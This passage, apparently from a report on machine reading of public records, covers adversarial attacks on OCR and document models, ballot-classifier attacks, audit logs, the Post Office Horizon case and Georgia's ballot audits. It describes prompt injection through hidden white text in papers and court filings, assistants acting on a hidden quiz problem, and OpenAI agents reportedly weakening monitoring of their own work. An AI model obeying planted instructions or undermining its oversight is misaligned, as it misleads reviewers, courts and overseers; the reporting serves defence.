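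The method was also harder to use on paper, because changes strong enough to survive printing and scanning usually made the image so noisy that Tesseract rejected it. A few examples still worked, including a printed "superiority" that Tesseract read as "inferiority". In 2018, the method was therefore a realistic threat to an office that accepted image files and read them with a known program, but a much weaker one to an office that scanned paper.

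### Spoiling an answer and choosing one

Offices now often ask a model questions about a page, such as what the total on an invoice is. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, 5,349 questions about 1,285 document pages. They then added a visible watermark to each page, asked the questions again, and counted how many of each model's previously correct answers were now wrong.

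| Watermark | Correct answers lost, Qwen2.5-VL | Correct answers lost, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| With random changes of similar strength | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| With changes calculated to mislead the model | 96.8% | 71.9% |

The middle row rules out the simplest explanation, that any disturbance of that size would confuse the models. Covering up words does not explain the result either, because on Qwen the calculated watermark did as much damage when nearly all of it lay in blank parts of the page.

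Fifteen volunteers rated the pages without knowing which version they were seeing. They judged all the text readable on about 98% of pages with calculated watermarks, compared with 98.4% with ordinary ones and 99.2% with none. A clerk would probably see a normal page marked "confidential".

Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, which converts whole pages into text. Its error score rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84, on a scale where 1 means almost nothing matches. The damage happened mainly at an early step, when the program locates the blocks of text. When they supplied the correct layout from the clean page, the program read the altered page almost normally. Without that layout, it found no content on 37 of 200 pages.

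An office would notice an empty result, but some failures were less obvious. In one example, Qwen gave 100,000,000 pounds where the page showed 26,761. A check against plausible values would catch that error but not a wrong figure of 27,000.

The attacker in this study needed access to the part of the model that processes images, and had to prepare each page separately. Altered pages worked poorly on unrelated models. InternVL lost 12% of its correct answers on pages made for Qwen, barely more than it lost with an ordinary watermark. But a smaller model from the same family as InternVL lost half of its correct answers on pages made for InternVL. An office that builds its reader on a free, public model may therefore be easier to attack, because outsiders can test their altered pages on a closely related model. Both of the main models were small by current standards, and the researchers used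 image files rather than printed pages.

Han and colleagues made the models give wrong answers but did not try to choose what those answers would be. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) did, in *Counterfeit Answers*. They altered 1,000 invoice-related documents to try to make two models, Pix2Struct and Donut, give a particular reply to a question, such as "Unclear". Faint changes across the whole page succeeded nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. When they confined the changes to a small square in one corner, the rate stayed near 100% on Pix2Struct but fell below 20% on Donut.

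The models' other answers about the same document mostly did not change. This is more useful to a fraudster than corrupting every answer, because someone who spot-checks the supplier's name and the date would find both correct. Controlling several answers at once was harder, and on Donut, success dropped almost to zero with just two.

Pintore and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model and the exact question the office would ask, which they describe as an upper limit on what an attacker could do. The models were also small and already unreliable on these documents, scoring 51% and 41% on a measure of how closely their answers matched the right ones. The researchers say the method could produce any text, including payment amounts, but they tested only a handful of stock phrases.

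Most outsiders can send a page to a service and see the text that comes back, but they cannot see inside the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to attack the model DeepSeek-OCR under those conditions. In their pilot, none of the nine pages met their threshold for success, and attempts to make the model produce chosen text on Chinese pages left its output unchanged.

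That threshold was demanding because the new text had to be almost completely unlike the original. On demonstration pages outside the formal test, the method did cause serious failures. One page's output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated itself, and another lost almost three-quarters of its text, but the phrase the researchers wanted never appeared. Sun and colleagues have not finished their planned experiments and warn against treating the pilot's results as a success rate for this or any other model.

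So far, it is much easier to make the machine misread a page than to make it read specific false text, which has worked reliably only with full access to the model. Changing a school's 140 to 190 requires specific false text. Causing a misreading is enough for someone who must submit a document and would prefer that nobody notice what it says, such as a supplier whose contract contains a penalty clause.

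Many offices use a two-step system, in which OCR software finds the words and their positions and a second model interprets them. According to *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen Tien and Le, 2025), these systems remain common partly because they record where each value came from, which helps auditors. Shifting the recorded positions, altering the images and changing some characters cut one model's accuracy score by up to 29 points on one collection of forms. The same altered data cut another model's score by 56 points and a third's by less than 8.

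Part of that attack changes the data passed between the two steps. A school that only submits a form cannot do that directly, but a technician with access to the ministry's system could.

### Ballots that look blank

Most American voters mark paper ballots by filling in bubbles, and a scanner detects whether each bubble is marked. Some scanners do this by measuring how much light the bubble reflects. Researchers have proposed using trained classifiers instead, which are models that sort images into categories, because they may handle ticks, crosses and faint marks better.

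*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes what could happen if someone took control of a company that prints ballots. That person could add marks to empty bubbles that voters wouldn't notice but that would make the classifier read the bubbles as filled. If a voter leaves that contest blank, the scanner records a vote that nobody cast. If the voter chooses another candidate, the scanner detects two votes and should return the ballot.

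The team trained six generic classifiers and did not test any tabulator in use. No manufacturer had yet certified a machine to the newest federal guidelines, so the manufacturers' methods were not public. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, extended the work with four generic classifiers and six kinds of alteration. They printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles. Six election-security experts looked at printed examples and decided by majority vote how strong each kind of alteration could be before people would notice it.

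The table gives the share of altered bubbles that each classifier still read correctly. The 2025 results cover only blank bubbles, altered at a strength the team judged invisible on paper. The 2026 figures are each classifier's worst result across the six kinds, at strengths the experts judged invisible.

| Classifier | 2025, image files | 2025, after printing and scanning | 2026, image files | 2026, after printing and scanning |
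|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, a very simple model | 0% | 0% | 50% | 55% |
| SimpleCNN, a small image network | 0% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| VGG-16, a larger network | 0% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| ResNet-20, another common network | 0% | 96% | 0% | 97% |
| Twins, a newer design | 0% | 84% | Not tested | Not tested |
| CaiT, also a newer design | 0% | 14% | 50% | 50% |

Half of the bubbles in the 2026 test were filled in. Classifiers usually read the filled ones correctly even when altered, so a score near 50% probably means the classifier misread nearly every blank one.

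Printing protected some classifiers but not others. A laser printer has no grey ink, so it imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which destroyed much of the faint alterations. ResNet-20 failed completely on altered image files but did about as well on altered paper bubbles as on normal ones. The SVM and CaiT failed on paper too, so a larger or more modern model did not make a ballot reader safer.

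Tests on image files alone would therefore rank the classifiers wrongly. The kinds of alteration that did the most damage in files also didn't always do the most damage on paper, and Kamal and colleagues conclude that any test of an attack or a defence for ballots has to include printing. A classifier that resists the known attacks may still fail against a new one. VGG-16 read every altered bubble correctly on paper in the 2025 study, which tried one kind of alteration, but a different kind cut its score to 71% a year later.

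### Untidy marks

A classifier also has to read marks from honest voters who don't fill in bubbles neatly. When trained only on blank and properly filled bubbles, all six of the 2025 classifiers scored at least 99.9% on neat marks, but below 80% on a larger set that included grey patches close to the borderline between a mark and no mark. Training on the borderline cases raised accuracy on the larger set to between 91% and 94% for five of the six, but the SVM got worse.

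Kamal and colleagues used more realistic stray marks, such as ticks, crosses, scribbles and the dots people leave when they rest a pen on the paper. Classifiers trained only on clean bubbles scored about 90% to 92% on a mix of clean bubbles and stray marks. They read the clean bubbles perfectly, and those were probably about two-thirds of the images. If so, the classifiers misread roughly a quarter of the stray marks. After training on stray marks as well, they scored 98% or better on the whole set.

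In the 2025 study, most of the classifiers became easier to fool after training on borderline marks, and the attacks on paper did not work against those trained only on clean bubbles. Mahmood and colleagues say election officials still cannot accept the clean-bubble classifiers, which are less accurate, because that would mean miscounting real votes in every election to guard against an attack that may never happen.

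### How realistic is the ballot attack?

Both teams assume the attacker has the full details of the classifier. They argue this is realistic for elections, because the newest federal guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines interpret marks. The public needs that openness to check the machines, but it also helps an attacker. It is less clear whether a manufacturer would have to publish every number inside a trained model.

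The printing company is a single point of failure, like the counting program in a paperless machine. Bubbles on a ballot should all look identical, so one tampered design could appear on every ballot the company prints. Kamal and colleagues add that ballot printers tend to be small firms without strong cybersecurity teams. These experiments used office printers and scanners, which may not behave like commercial equipment. Commercial printing adds less noise, so it could preserve more of the hidden signal.

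The attack would also leave traces, because voters who had chosen another candidate would have their ballots returned for containing two votes. Many such returns would look suspicious. The 2025 team thinks a presidential race is an unlikely target, because nearly everyone votes in it. Local contests are more exposed, since many voters skip them and the margins can be small.

The paper ballot remains correct. A person counting by hand sees an empty bubble, so an audit of enough ballots should expose a false result, though auditors could not tell from the ballots why the scanner was wrong. But local races may get fewer audits than national ones.

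### Text meant only for the machine

A much simpler trick requires no knowledge of the model. The author of a document adds instructions that people cannot see but software can read, for example in white text on a white background. Security researchers call this prompt injection because it puts instructions into material that the model is only supposed to read.

*AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. Scientists normally review each other's papers before publication, and most journals and conferences forbid them to leave the job to AI. These authors expected some reviewers to do it anyway, so they told the AI to give a favourable review or leave out weaknesses. Smithsonian Magazine's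 *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that the journal *Nature* then found 18 such papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

*Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article from the Dutch university news site Cursor, reports that one author withdrew his paper, while another defended the hidden text as protection against "lazy reviewers". *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) rejects that defence because a trap for cheating reviewers would only need to make the use of AI detectable, perhaps through an odd word in the review, whereas the hidden instructions consistently favoured the authors. The paper also points out that authors could insert the text for the review and delete it before publication, so searches of published papers would miss it.

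It was unclear in 2025 how often AI reviewers obeyed hidden instructions, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*, which cites Nature. Controlled studies have since partly answered this. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which surveys them, reports that in several review systems, hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses mentioned.

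### Courts and a quiz

Lawyers and litigants have also tried this. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais for using white text in a filing to tell an AI how to assess the case, according to *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), an article on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas.

In August a United States court, located in Connecticut according to LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026), punished a man who was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer. He had hidden tiny white text in a filing, telling any AI model that read it to "aim to ensure remediation" (Koebler 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). Strange white gaps on the page exposed the text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*.

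The judge called it "serious litigation abuse" and barred him from filing documents electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) calls the case the first known of its kind in an American court. According to Techdirt, he responded by hiding more instructions.

These are only the cases somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many other filings, bids or applications contain hidden text. Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned a year earlier that an AI tool summarising a legal brief reads all the text in the file, including words the judge never sees.

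Hidden text can change the task a model performs without looking like an order or making any answer wrong. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (November 2026) described one small test, which involved giving an algebra quiz to two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and asking them for worked answers. One version of the file contained an extra problem that did not appear on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. Their mathematics was correct, so someone checking only the answers would have found no mistake.

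### Persuasion in plain sight

An author may be able to sway an AI reviewer without hiding anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstracts of research papers, without changing the science or knowing which model would review them. When the AI had first recommended rejection, the rewording improved the review more than half the time. The AI reviewers also became more confident and gave higher soundness scores, which rewording should not affect.

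If a system like Diella ever scores bids, a bidder could use a similar model to rewrite a proposal until its wording scored well. Human evaluators also respond to good writing, but their tastes differ, while a single model would favor the same wording in every bid. Rules against hidden text would not prevent this, and an office can hardly ban good wording.

### How well the defences work

An office can guard against invisible text by turning each file into an image before the model reads it, so that the model gets only what a person would see. White words on a white background then disappear, although very pale ones might not. Printing and scanning a document has much the same effect, so a ministry that collects paper forms faces little risk from hidden text. Neither method protects against persuasive wording or altered images.

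Relying on the model to report hidden text is less safe. Lawyers who tested several models found that some quickly pointed it out and others did not, according to Techdirt. Howard's two assistants noticed that something was wrong but still acted on the hidden text.

Changing an image before the model reads it can weaken an adversarial example. When Han and colleagues shrank a sample of their altered pages, Qwen lost between 17% and 25% of its correct answers instead of 98%. Shrinking helped InternVL much less, and the model still lost at least 49%. When the researchers designed pages to withstand shrinking, they recovered part of the attack's effect on Qwen. A defence that works against an unprepared attacker may therefore fail once attackers know about it.

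Another approach is to train a model on many altered images paired with the correct readings. Song and Shmatikov thought this would be harder for text than for ordinary image recognition, because a page can contain any string of characters, so no training set could cover every possible misreading. They knew of no technique that guaranteed protection.

Researchers have also worked on the related problem of text that is hard for a machine to read. *ArmorOCR* (2026) reviews methods that crop, resize or zoom out from an image while reading it, and describes them as effective but slower. These methods are mainly meant to recover difficult or disguised words, not to protect a page that already looks normal. *ArmorOCR* also notes that the usual OCR benchmarks contain few deliberately deceptive images, so a vendor's high score on them is little evidence of resistance to attack.

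Encryption and integrity checks do not help against a document that was misleading from the start. As Pintore and colleagues explain, these measures can show that nobody altered an invoice after the supplier uploaded it, but the supplier may be the attacker.

For ballots, Mahmood and colleagues recommend more openness about how machines read marks, standard rules for judging what voters meant, classifiers that interpret marks more as people do, and private warnings to voters whose ballots have ambiguous marks. They propose these as directions for work and did not test them against the attack.

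Comparing the model's figures with the paper forms would catch a backdoor, and it also catches an adversarial example, because people can still read the correct figures on the page. The check is weaker when the model gives an opinion, such as a score for a bid. If hidden or persuasive text raises that score from six to eight, the page contains no correct score to compare it with.

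## What record lets others detect a wrong result?

Checking a figure against its source works only if the source still exists and the software did not write it. Offices keep two kinds of record, logs and independent evidence, and people call both audit trails. A log is what a system writes about its own work, such as who signed in, which file it opened and what number it stored. Independent evidence would exist whatever the software did, such as a paper form that a head teacher filled in or a ballot that a voter marked with a pen.

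NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, written for a committee that advises on American voting-machine standards, explains why logs cannot replace such evidence. Only the voters know what they chose, so once they have gone home, officials cannot find a vote that a machine recorded wrongly but consistently in all its records. The group examined ways to audit elections without relying on paper, and all of them left room for undetectable errors. One was a second electronic record made by a separate program. Offices often require two people to approve a payment, because two people seldom make the same mistake or join the same fraud. Separately written programs, however, can share components, so the same fault may affect both.

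### Convicted on the system's own figures

For years, the British Post Office prosecuted people based on records from its own accounting system, Horizon. Fujitsu supplied the system, which local branches used from 1999. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch.

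Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases based on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases. In 2010 a jury found Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, guilty of stealing £74,609, although she blamed Horizon. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

In December 2019 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by Alan Bates and more than 500 others, that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". It had faults that could create false shortfalls, and Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

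Sub-postmasters had some independent evidence because they could count the cash in the till, but the count showed only how much money there was. The figure for how much there should have been came from Horizon alone. Fujitsu also kept an archive of transactions with digital seals meant to reveal later changes, and its staff signed statements assuring courts of the data's integrity. Such seals cannot show whether Horizon recorded a transaction correctly.

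English law made these figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless somebody produced evidence that it had not. A sub-postmaster therefore had to find faults in a system whose error records were held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, which still applied when that exercise closed.

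### A log that reveals later changes

Engineers can make it very hard to alter a log secretly. The usual method relies on a cryptographic hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

1. The system writes its first entry, "form 412 read as 140", and computes the entry's fingerprint.
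2. The second entry contains its own text and the fingerprint of the first. The system computes a fingerprint of both together.
3. Each later entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so the newest fingerprint depends on everything in the log.
4. At regular intervals the system sends the newest fingerprint to outsiders, such as the national audit office and the teachers' union, who keep it.
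5. Anyone who later receives the log can recompute all the fingerprints and compare the result with the copy an outsider kept.

If a technician changes 140 to 190 a month later, the first entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in the second entry. The technician can recompute the second entry and all the later ones, but the final fingerprint will differ from the copies outsiders hold. If no outsider holds a copy, the technician can rewrite the whole log undetected. Outsiders also have to compare their copies with each other, since a dishonest operator could send different fingerprints to different people.

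These logs show that nobody has changed a record since the system wrote it, but not that the record was true. If the model misreads 140 as 190, the logs will preserve 190, and they will omit any form that nobody scanned. NIST's working group likewise noted that digitally signing a record would not reveal a mismatch between the record and what the voter had entered. The logs protect against people who can edit the database after the model has read the form.

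Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes exam marking but not public procurement.

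Article 12 does not require fingerprints or copies held by outsiders, so the organisation that runs a system may be the only one that holds its logs. The software can sometimes weaken the monitoring of its own work. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had taken routine instructions as permission to do this.

### Georgia bans its own counting method

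Georgia's scanners count the QR code on each ballot, not the printed text that voters can read. Georgians have argued for two years over which of these records should decide an election.

In 2024 Georgia's legislature passed Senate Bill 189, which made the printed text the official vote and banned counting by codes from 1 July 2026, but it never paid for a replacement. The New Republic's *Georgia Republicans Are Setting Up Their Midterm Elections to Fail* (2026) traces the ban to activists who falsely blame voting machines for Donald Trump's defeat in 2020. Security researchers also wanted votes counted from something the voter can read, but for different reasons.

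Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger told a hearing in January 2026 that each ballot has 16 to 20 races, and that hand-counting them all would cost far more than the $5 million set aside for hand-counting two. Joseph Kirk, who runs elections in Bartow County, told The New Republic that poll workers make more errors the longer they count.

Raffensperger proposed an alternative in which the scanners would still count QR codes on election night and OCR software would later read the printed text from the scanners' pictures of the ballots. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) put the cost at about $300,000 per election. Asked whether this would be legal, Raffensperger said that was a question for a lawyer.

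A company called Enhanced Voting had already run the software on the state's ballot images from the 2024 general election, as an unofficial check of 1,955 races. Almost all the inconsistencies came from unclear marks on absentee ballots, AJC reported at the time.

### Appel's objections

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University, opposed the plan in *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He objected to every step between the voter and the vote total.

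| Step | Appel's objection |
|---|---|
| The touchscreen prints the ballot | Hacked software could print the wrong choice, and only about 7% of voters check carefully |
| The scanner saves a picture of the ballot | Hacked software could save an invented picture |
| The county's election computer stores the pictures | Its security is very weak, so someone could alter the files |
| The county uploads them to Enhanced Voting | It is unclear what controls protect the upload |
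| Enhanced Voting reads them | Anyone at the company could change the pictures or the totals |

Appel, who noted that he is not a lawyer, also thought the plan was probably illegal. State officials sometimes called the OCR reading a "tabulation" and sometimes a "verification". Georgia law requires the federal Election Assistance Commission to certify a tabulation system, and it had not certified this one. If the reading was only a verification, the real count still came from the QR codes, which the new law forbade.

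His touchscreen objection applies to any count of these ballots, even one by hand, while the others apply only to counts made from pictures. The OCR software reads the pictures that the scanners produce, so someone who controlled a scanner could make it report a false total and produce false pictures to match. *UnclearBallot* (2019) had already shown that software can alter ballot images. Matt Bernhard, who co-wrote it, now directs security and auditing at Enhanced Voting.

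### The state's case

Raffensperger's office could cite strong results from the November 2025 election. Enhanced Voting examined all 1,581,539 ballots cast and recalculated the results of all 1,032 contests. *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ballots with discrepancies. Eleven were hand-marked ballots on which reviewers had interpreted the voter's intention differently, and two had text that the auditors could not read. Only one had printed text that disagreed with the vote the system had recorded, and no winner changed.

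The audit also found an error that a recount of QR codes might have missed. The printed text on one Hall County ballot did not match the electronic record used for the total. This error made two statewide margins wrong by two votes each. Officials rescanned that batch of ballots and corrected the result.

Raffensperger concluded that touchscreens were more accurate and more secure than hand marking, mainly because of the May 2026 primary. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) reports 159 discrepancies among that primary's 2,081,900 ballots. Only 16 were on the roughly two million ballots printed by touchscreens (about one in 127,000), while 143 were on the 43,833 hand-marked ballots (about one in 300). In the June runoffs, all 23 discrepancies were on hand-marked ballots, according to the same office's *New Georgia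 Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026).

The figures support a narrower claim, because a discrepancy here means that two readings of the same sheet disagreed. Clean printed text and a QR code from the same machine will nearly always agree, while people and scanners can disagree about a faint pen mark. If a touchscreen printed the wrong candidate in both the text and the code, there would be no discrepancy. The comparison therefore measures how easy the ballots are to read, but doesn't show whether the touchscreens recorded what voters chose. Raffensperger also compared the touchscreens with "hand-marked, hand-counted ballots", although Georgia counts its hand-marked ballots with scanners.

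Enhanced Voting was more cautious than its client. Wilson and colleagues write that an image audit cannot replace other methods, and that officials could settle the Hall County case only by going back to the paper. Their method also assumes that the counties supply complete and honest data, because the voting system does not sign its files in a way that lets auditors check. They had no reason to doubt the data. They recommend pairing image audits with hand checks of the paper. The hand checks make a system software independent, meaning that a hidden software error cannot change the winner without being detected.

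Appel acknowledged that an earlier image audit had helped reveal that three counties had included test ballots in their certified results. But he pointed out that counties could have found these ballots by basic bookkeeping, without reading any images.

### The deadline moves

In April 2026 the legislature adjourned without agreeing on a replacement. Election-security advocates asked the State Election Board to make counties use hand-marked paper ballots, the emergency backup for power cuts. Travis Doss, who runs elections in Richmond County, objected that his poll workers had never used that system and that his county alone would need more than 60 versions of the ballot. The board rejected the proposal 4–1, according to AJC's *State Election Board rejects paper ballots amid looming voting mess* (2026). John Fervier, the chair, said the board had no authority to make the change.

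The postponement of the ban in June kept the QR codes as the official count for the midterms. The same law created hand recounts, but only for eight statewide offices, when the race is one of the top two contests on the ballot and the margin is half a percentage point or less. ABC News notes that races for the US Senate and House do not qualify.

Appel preferred to have voters mark ballots with a pen, the existing scanners count them, and people check a sample of the paper afterwards. Most Georgia voters do not mark their ballots with a pen, but the state does check a sample.

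### How a small sample can test a result

A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly chosen paper ballots with a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Officials first choose a risk limit, often 5%. If the announced winner actually lost, a 5% limit means the audit has at most a 5% chance of approving the result and at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which replaces the machine's result.

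The simplest version is a ballot-polling audit, which needs only the reported totals from the machines. Its best-known form is BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012. Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%. Auditors draw ballots at random and keep a running score, starting at 1. They multiply the score by 0.55 ÷ 0.50, or 1.1, for each ballot marked for A, and by 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9, for each ballot marked for B. Each multiplier is the probability of drawing such a ballot if the reported result is correct, divided by the probability of drawing it in an exact tie. Auditors approve the result when the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

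To see why this limits the risk, suppose that A did not really win. A's true share of the ballots, *p*, is then at most 0.5, and the average multiplier is

> 1.1 × *p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) = 0.9 + 0.2*p*,

which is at most 1. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a game that is fair at best. A theorem in probability, Ville's inequality, says that such a gambler has at most one chance in 20 of ever holding £20, no matter how long the game lasts. Auditors can therefore look at the score after every ballot and continue for as long as they like without exceeding the 5% limit.

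The same numbers give the amount of work when the reported result is right. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. Each ballot then adds on average

> 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

to the logarithm of the score, which has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0050 gives about 600 ballots. For a reported result of 51% to 49%, the average gain is only about 0.00020, so the auditors need about 15,000. For small margins the expected number is close to 2 × ln 20 ÷ *m*², where *m* is the margin as a fraction.

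| Reported margin | Ballots needed on average, 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 150 |
| 10 points | about 600 |
| 5 points | about 2,400 |
| 2 points | about 15,000 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 |

These are averages. With a 10-point margin, about one audit in ten would need more than 1,200 ballots even though the result was right. The figures also assume two candidates and no blank votes.

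The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots an audit must check unless the electorate is small, so 15,000 ballots would be enough for a 2-point race with five million voters. In a town where 3,000 people voted, an audit of a 2-point race would probably turn into a full count. Close local contests therefore cost the most to audit relative to their size.

### November 2026

In Georgia's version, workers hand-count whole batches of ballots and compare each total with the machine's total for the same batch. They count the printed text, not the QR code, according to AJC's description of the 2024 audit. State law has required audits since 2020. For the May 2026 primary, officials audited two races at once for the first time, with a 5% risk limit, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

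Before the midterms, Raffensperger raised the number of audits from two to 20, as WSB-TV's *Georgia's secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) reported. On 12 November, nine days after the vote, state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to generate the random number used to select the ballots for audit. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) quotes Raffensperger as saying that he stood by the results, but that Ronald Reagan had taught his party to "trust but verify".

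The audit finished six days later. Workers had counted 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches, covering 20 contests, including all 14 congressional races, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). The hand counts matched the reported results in 99.98% of the 1.54 million votes checked, leaving about 300 differences, which officials attributed to normal hand-counting error. Tagami (2026), in *It's official*, reported on 21 November that Democrats had won every statewide constitutional office and that Raffensperger, a Republican, had certified the results.

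No source found so far reports an OCR audit of the November ballots. The hand count is better evidence than an OCR audit would have been, because it did not rely on the scanners' images. It is strong evidence that the QR codes matched the printed text and that the scanners added up the votes correctly, but it cannot show that the touchscreens printed what voters chose. Groves found no indication that anyone had tampered with the machines during an election.

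### Check the paper before checking the count

An audit compares the reported result with the paper ballots in storage. If somebody has swapped, removed or added any, the audit will confirm whatever the paper now shows. Auditors therefore first need to check the chain of custody, which is the record of who held the paper at each moment and how they protected it.

Officials compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in, and the number of boxes in storage with the number that left the polling stations. They check the seal numbers against those written down on election night. They also need a complete list of batches, because auditors draw their sample from that list and cannot draw a ballot from a box missing from it.

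In Fulton County, Georgia's largest, poll workers' errors led to more than 3,000 ballots being counted twice in 2020, according to The New Republic. In January 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of thousands of the county's ballots after a referral from a Trump appointee. Anyone recounting them now would have to trust the FBI's custody as well as the county's.

Much of this work depends on election staff, observers from rival parties, and whoever holds the keys. A ministry or election office that removes these people to make a process safer may end up with paper records that nobody can vouch for.

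### The same design for a scanned form

A ministry that reads school forms by machine could borrow most of this.

1. An office that does not run the model stores the original forms and checks them against the list of schools, so that none are missing.
2. The model reads the forms, and the ministry publishes all the figures. If some are confidential, it gives outsiders a fingerprint of the whole database instead.
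3. After that, officials roll dice in public to choose which forms to check.
4. Two people read each chosen form and write down the number without seeing the model's answer.
5. An auditor compares the numbers and investigates each difference. If there are too many, people read more forms, and if necessary all of them.

Step 2 has to come before step 3. If the technicians knew which forms the auditors would check, they could correct those and leave the rest false. Choosing the sample with dice prevents an official from avoiding forms that might reveal a problem. The readers in step 4 should not see the model's answer, because a person who expects 190 may well see 190 in a badly written 140.

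Such a sample can show that errors are rare, but not that there are none. If auditors check 300 random forms and find no errors, they can be fairly sure that the model misread fewer than 1% of all the forms, because at a 1% error rate the chance of drawing 300 correct forms is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 5,000 schools, that could still leave errors at nearly 50 of them.

Auditors of company accounts often sample by value, so that each pound has the same chance of selection, and a ministry could do this with pupils. A form wrongly recorded as 1,400 pupils would then be ten times as likely to be checked as one recorded as 140. This method is good at catching inflated figures but often misses figures that are too low. Publishing the forms, as Indonesia did with Sirekap, would work better for those, because schools that lost money would complain.

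### What open records cost voters

Publishing the evidence is harder when it has to be anonymous. Anyone can request Georgia's electronic record of every ballot, with no names attached, and use it to check the count. The scanners are supposed to shuffle these records so that nobody can tell who cast which ballot. In October 2022 researchers disclosed that the shuffle was not truly random and that somebody could reverse it. The manufacturer's software update fixes the flaw, but Georgia had not installed it by the May 2026 primary.

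Max Springer, who is not a security researcher, tested the consequences for that primary in CITP's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026). Using public records and $20 worth of AI tools, Springer took a few hours to recover the order of 1.52 million ballots, which were 98.9% of the in-person ballots in 114 of the 139 counties examined. Public files alone were enough to identify the exact ballots of about 1% of early voters. With further public records from Heard County, one of the smallest in the state, Springer could match most of its 650 early voters to their ballots.

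Brumback (2026) points out in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* that the flaw does not let anyone change a vote. But it could make older kinds of tampering, such as buying or threatening voters, more effective by revealing how people voted.

State officials told Groves they were working with vendors to scramble the records before release. They had also told counties to black out some information and refuse certain requests. They consider these steps adequate without money for an upgrade, but some advocates want more.

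Both responses make it harder for outsiders to check elections. Scrambling records does less harm than withholding them, because anyone can still add up the scrambled records and compare the totals with the official ones. However, NIST's working group noted that checking a single paper ballot against its electronic record requires an identifier that both share. If scrambling removes that link, auditors lose the most efficient kind of audit. New random identifiers would preserve the link and keep the order secret, but in a small precinct where only one person asked for a particular kind of ballot, even a perfect shuffle would not hide that person's vote.

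## Do people, or other machines, catch the system's mistakes?

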